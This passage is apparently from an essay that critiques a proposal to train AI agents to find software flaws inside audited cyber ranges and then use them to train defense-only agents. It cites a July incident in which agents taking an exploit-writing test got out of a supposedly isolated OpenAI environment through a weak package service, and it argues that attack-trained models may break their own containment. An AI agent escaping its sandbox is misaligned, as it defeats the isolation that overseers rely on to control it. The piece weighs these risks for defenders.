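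They propose better tests covering every stage of an attack, and agents trained to find flaws in real software. Strict rules would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, and developers would use what the agents learned to train other agents that can only defend.

When the proposal was made in February 2026, its premise was still partly a forecast. The attacks of the following months support that premise, particularly the PaperCut campaign and the spread of ARTEX. Learning from a friendly attacker is also an ordinary idea in security, since defenders have long hired people to attack their systems.

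The most obvious objection comes from the July break-in, when the agents were also taking an exploit-writing test in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. An audit might have found the weak package service beforehand, but OpenAI had tested the sandbox and missed the flaws. If agents were trained to attack, the most dangerous models would be contained by the kind of barrier they are best at breaking.

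Their own argument against access controls also counts against the plan. They warn that even restricted models can leak, or that others can rebuild them. If that is true of ordinary models, it is also true of a model trained to attack, which would be worth more to a thief.

Training agents only on defense may also fail to produce agents that can only defend. Zhuo and colleagues argue that removing attack examples from a model's training leaves its attacking skill largely intact, because the skill comes from general reasoning. A strong agent trained only on defense would presumably keep that reasoning. Defense-only agents may be possible if they are small and do one narrow job, such as checking permissions, but they would then be worse at finding subtle flaws, which is what makes strong models valuable.

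Training for attack may also add less than its supporters hope. General models have become capable attackers without it, and GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra on ExploitGym was modest. A defender can learn a lot by running an existing model against a copy of its own network, without making the model more inclined to attack. Defenders who already have more confirmed flaws than they can repair would probably benefit more from an agent trained to fix them.
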